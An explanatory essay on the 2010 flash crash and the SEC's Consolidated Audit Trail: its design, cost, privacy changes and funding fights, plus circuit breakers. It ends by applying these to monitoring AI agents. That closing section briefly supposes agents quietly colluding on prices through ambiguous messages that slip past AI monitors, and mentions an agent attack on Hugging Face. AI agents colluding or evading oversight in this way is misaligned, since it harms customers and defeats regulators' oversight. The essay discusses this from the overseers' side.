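| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then rose |
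| Until about 3:00 | Buyers vanished for many individual shares, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those of moments before |

The selling program made the fall worse because it sold more when trading was heavy, whether or not there were more buyers. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. But high-frequency traders' programs were passing the same contracts back and forth. If that raised the total to 30,000, the selling program would try to sell 2,700, although no more people wanted to keep the contracts than before. In the seconds before the pause, the high-frequency programs traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

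The two regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and the full account on 30 September, 147 days after a crash that was mostly over in half an hour. They had to combine records that exchanges and brokers kept in different formats. Some records had no time of trade, and others did not identify the customer. Investigators also interviewed traders, according to the SEC's chairman, quoted in ThinkAdvisor (2010). A single record would have shortened the work of combining data but not the interviews, because an order does not include the trader's reason for placing it.

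### Following an order between firms

In July 2012 the SEC voted 3–2 to require a single trail. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) sets out the rule, known as Rule 613. Brokers and exchanges must report each time they receive, change, pass on, cancel or fill an order. A report contains:

- a code for the customer and a number for the order
- the firm that is reporting and, if the order moves, the firm that receives it
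- the date and time
- the price, quantity and other terms, with any changes
- the price and size of any resulting trade

Suppose an investor asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A calls the order A-51 and sends it to firm B. Firm B reports that it received A-51 and now calls it B-9. It then sends an order for 600 shares to one exchange as B-10 and an order for 400 to another as B-11. A central system matches the order numbers at each step and gives the whole chain one identifier. An investigator can then trace a trade on either exchange back to the investor.

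The SEC first wanted every order to carry one number from start to finish, but it dropped the requirement and had the central system match the records instead. The same method could have connected the three companies' logs in the mattress case without a shared job number, as long as the two companies in each handoff recorded the same number for it.

The SEC also dropped the proposed real-time reporting requirement, which many firms had questioned. Reports are due by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, so nobody can use the trail to stop a crash in progress. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reports that the two commissioners who voted against the rule objected to changes from the original proposal.

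### Twelve years and 154 trillion events

The exchanges submitted a plan for the trail in 2014, and the SEC approved it in 2016. They declared it fully operational in July 2024, 12 years after the rule. By then it was far larger than anyone had planned, as figures in the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) show:

| | 2016 estimate | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
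| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (2025 budget) |
| Cost per million records | $3.82 | $1.61 |

The last row divides cost by the number of records, and its recent figure uses a cost and a record count from different years. Still, the trail's cost per record probably fell even though its total cost more than quadrupled. The trail now receives about 611 billion records per trading day. Much of the growth in records came from options, where price quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

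The 2026 budget is down to $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved further savings, such as keeping data for less time and processing less of it, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The budgets cover the central system but not what brokers spend preparing their reports.

Even the 2025 budget of $248 million was small compared with the market. Americans trade more than 10 billion shares a day, so the budget came to about a hundredth of a cent per share.

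There is much less public evidence of what the trail achieves. Investigators use it to look for spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders and canceling them before they fill. Older records that list only completed trades cannot reveal this. The SEC has also cited the trail's data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Front-running means trading ahead of somebody else's large order to profit from the price change it will cause. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges told the SEC in June 2026 that there was "no realistic fallback" if it abandoned the trail.

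### The dispute over personal data

The original plan called for customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Conservative critics called this invasive, and a class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all. In 2020 the SEC dropped social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth, and in February 2025 it dropped names, addresses and birth years for Americans. The SEC explained in its *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) that criminals could use such details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already held.

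The case for collecting names dates from 2012, when the SEC complained that existing records often did not identify who had placed an order or show that two sets of orders came from the same customer. The customer code solves the second problem by letting regulators follow one person's trading across several brokers. They now have to ask a broker for the person's name, which is slower, but a thief who copied the whole trail would not get a list of names. The thief might still learn how large funds trade, which is valuable information.

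### Who pays and who decides

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, jointly own the trail, and each has one vote. FINRA complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes in 2025. Brokers had to help pay for the trail but have no vote, so they could not control its budget. A 2022 appeals court ruling prevents the SEC from giving them a vote under the present structure.

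In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let exchanges pass their own share of the cost on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, was among those who challenged it in court. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that a federal appeals court struck the plan down in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass on their share. The SEC approved a replacement in March 2026. The exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker now each pay a third, and exchanges may not charge brokers a separate fee to recover their third. The SEC considers this reasonable and wanted to keep the trail running during its review. Opponents have challenged the new plan in court too. Even if it survives, its charges to brokers end in March 2028.

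Both plans base the fees on completed trades, but the trail's volume depends on every quote and cancelled order. A firm that sends a million extra quotes without trading more adds to the trail's cost but pays no more in fees. A small fee per message would give firms a reason to send fewer, though it might also discourage useful quotes.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would report much the same data as now, and only authorised regulatory staff could use it, and only for regulatory purposes, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, had asked for this change, blaming flaws in the trail's funding and governance for the cost overruns. Project 2025, a conservative policy plan that the SEC's current chairman contributed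 to, had called for abolishing the trail. Public funding would end the quarrel between exchanges and brokers, but it would let a future Congress weaken the trail by cutting its budget.

### Stopping a crash while it happens

The five-second pause on 6 May, an example of a circuit breaker, gave traders time to place buy orders, and the price of the futures stopped falling. The trail could not have done this even if it had existed.

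The stock market's own circuit breakers did not trigger on 6 May, because they required the Dow Jones index to fall by 10% and it fell by a little over 9%. Regulators have since made them more sensitive, so a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now halts the market for 15 minutes at most times of day, and a 20% fall closes it until the next day. Some shares that had been trading at about $40 sold for a penny on 6 May. Individual shares now have price bands as well. For most large companies, trades must usually stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share with an average of $40 cannot trade below $38 or above $42.

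Pre-trade limits act even earlier, before an order reaches an exchange. Since the crash, the SEC has required brokers to check each order automatically and block those that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. A broker that caps single orders at $10 million would block a faulty program's order for $100 million of shares. Such a cap would not have stopped the selling program of 6 May, which divided its sale into many small orders.

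These restrictions leave nearly all trading unaffected, so they keep most of the value of coordination. They can still do harm, because a pause also blocks buyers whose orders would have helped a price recover. Regulators have to know how earlier crashes developed to set the thresholds well, which is a good reason to keep a record. They didn't need a complete record in 2010, since they introduced the first pauses for individual shares in June, more than three months before the final report.

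### From stock orders to agents' messages

The methods for linking records and hiding names would work well for AI agents. If each guest had a code, a regulator could see that one guest's agent had contacted 12 hotels without learning the guest's name.

Records of AI agents' messages would be much harder to interpret than records of stock orders. Every stock order has the same few fields, so a program can easily find traders who cancel 99% of their large orders. But an agent can write "Friday is going to be busy for all of us", which may be a friendly remark or a proposal to raise prices. A program cannot tell which by comparing numbers, and an AI monitor will make mistakes.

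The trail also works because every order passes through a broker or exchange that the SEC supervises and can punish for failing to report. But anyone can run an agent without a licence, and two agents can exchange messages without going through a supervised company. A law could require large booking sites and the companies that host agents to report, but it would not cover some agents.

Even the SEC does not oversee all the markets involved. The trail covers shares and their options, but the crash began in futures, which the CFTC regulates. If a similar crash happened today, the SEC could trace orders in thousands of shares but would still need the CFTC's records to find the program that started the selling. Agents that book hotels, move money and order medicines would fall under many more regulators.

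Circuit breakers would also be difficult to copy, because they depend on a measurement. Share prices are public, but no comparable number shows whether a group of agents is behaving badly. An operator could track simpler quantities, such as money spent per hour or the number of outside servers the agents contact. A limit on outside servers might have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not stop agents from quietly agreeing on a price.

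### Estimates of c and d

For stock orders, c is small compared with B. Getting the record built was the larger difficulty. The market had no complete trail for 12 years after the rule, and the owners and users still disagree about who should pay.

Agents' logs would cost more to use than stock order records, because somebody has to interpret free text. The investigation of OpenAI's agents cost about $300 per transcript, which would pay for the trail to handle roughly 186 million order records at the 2025 rate. This comparison understates the trail's cost, because its budget leaves out the time investigators spend on a case. Even so, the difference is a reason to put offers, acceptances and payments into fixed fields, which programs can check cheaply, and to read the surrounding text only when those fields look suspicious.

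d depends on the kind of harm. For a crash, it is close to zero on the day because the reports arrive the next morning, though a record can help regulators prevent later crashes. For manipulation, d could be substantial, since a court can order a trader to give up the profits and the threat of discovery may deter others. At the 2026 budget, the central system would pay for itself if it prevented or recovered the equivalent of between three and four $47 million schemes a year. One publicly named case is too little evidence to tell whether it does.
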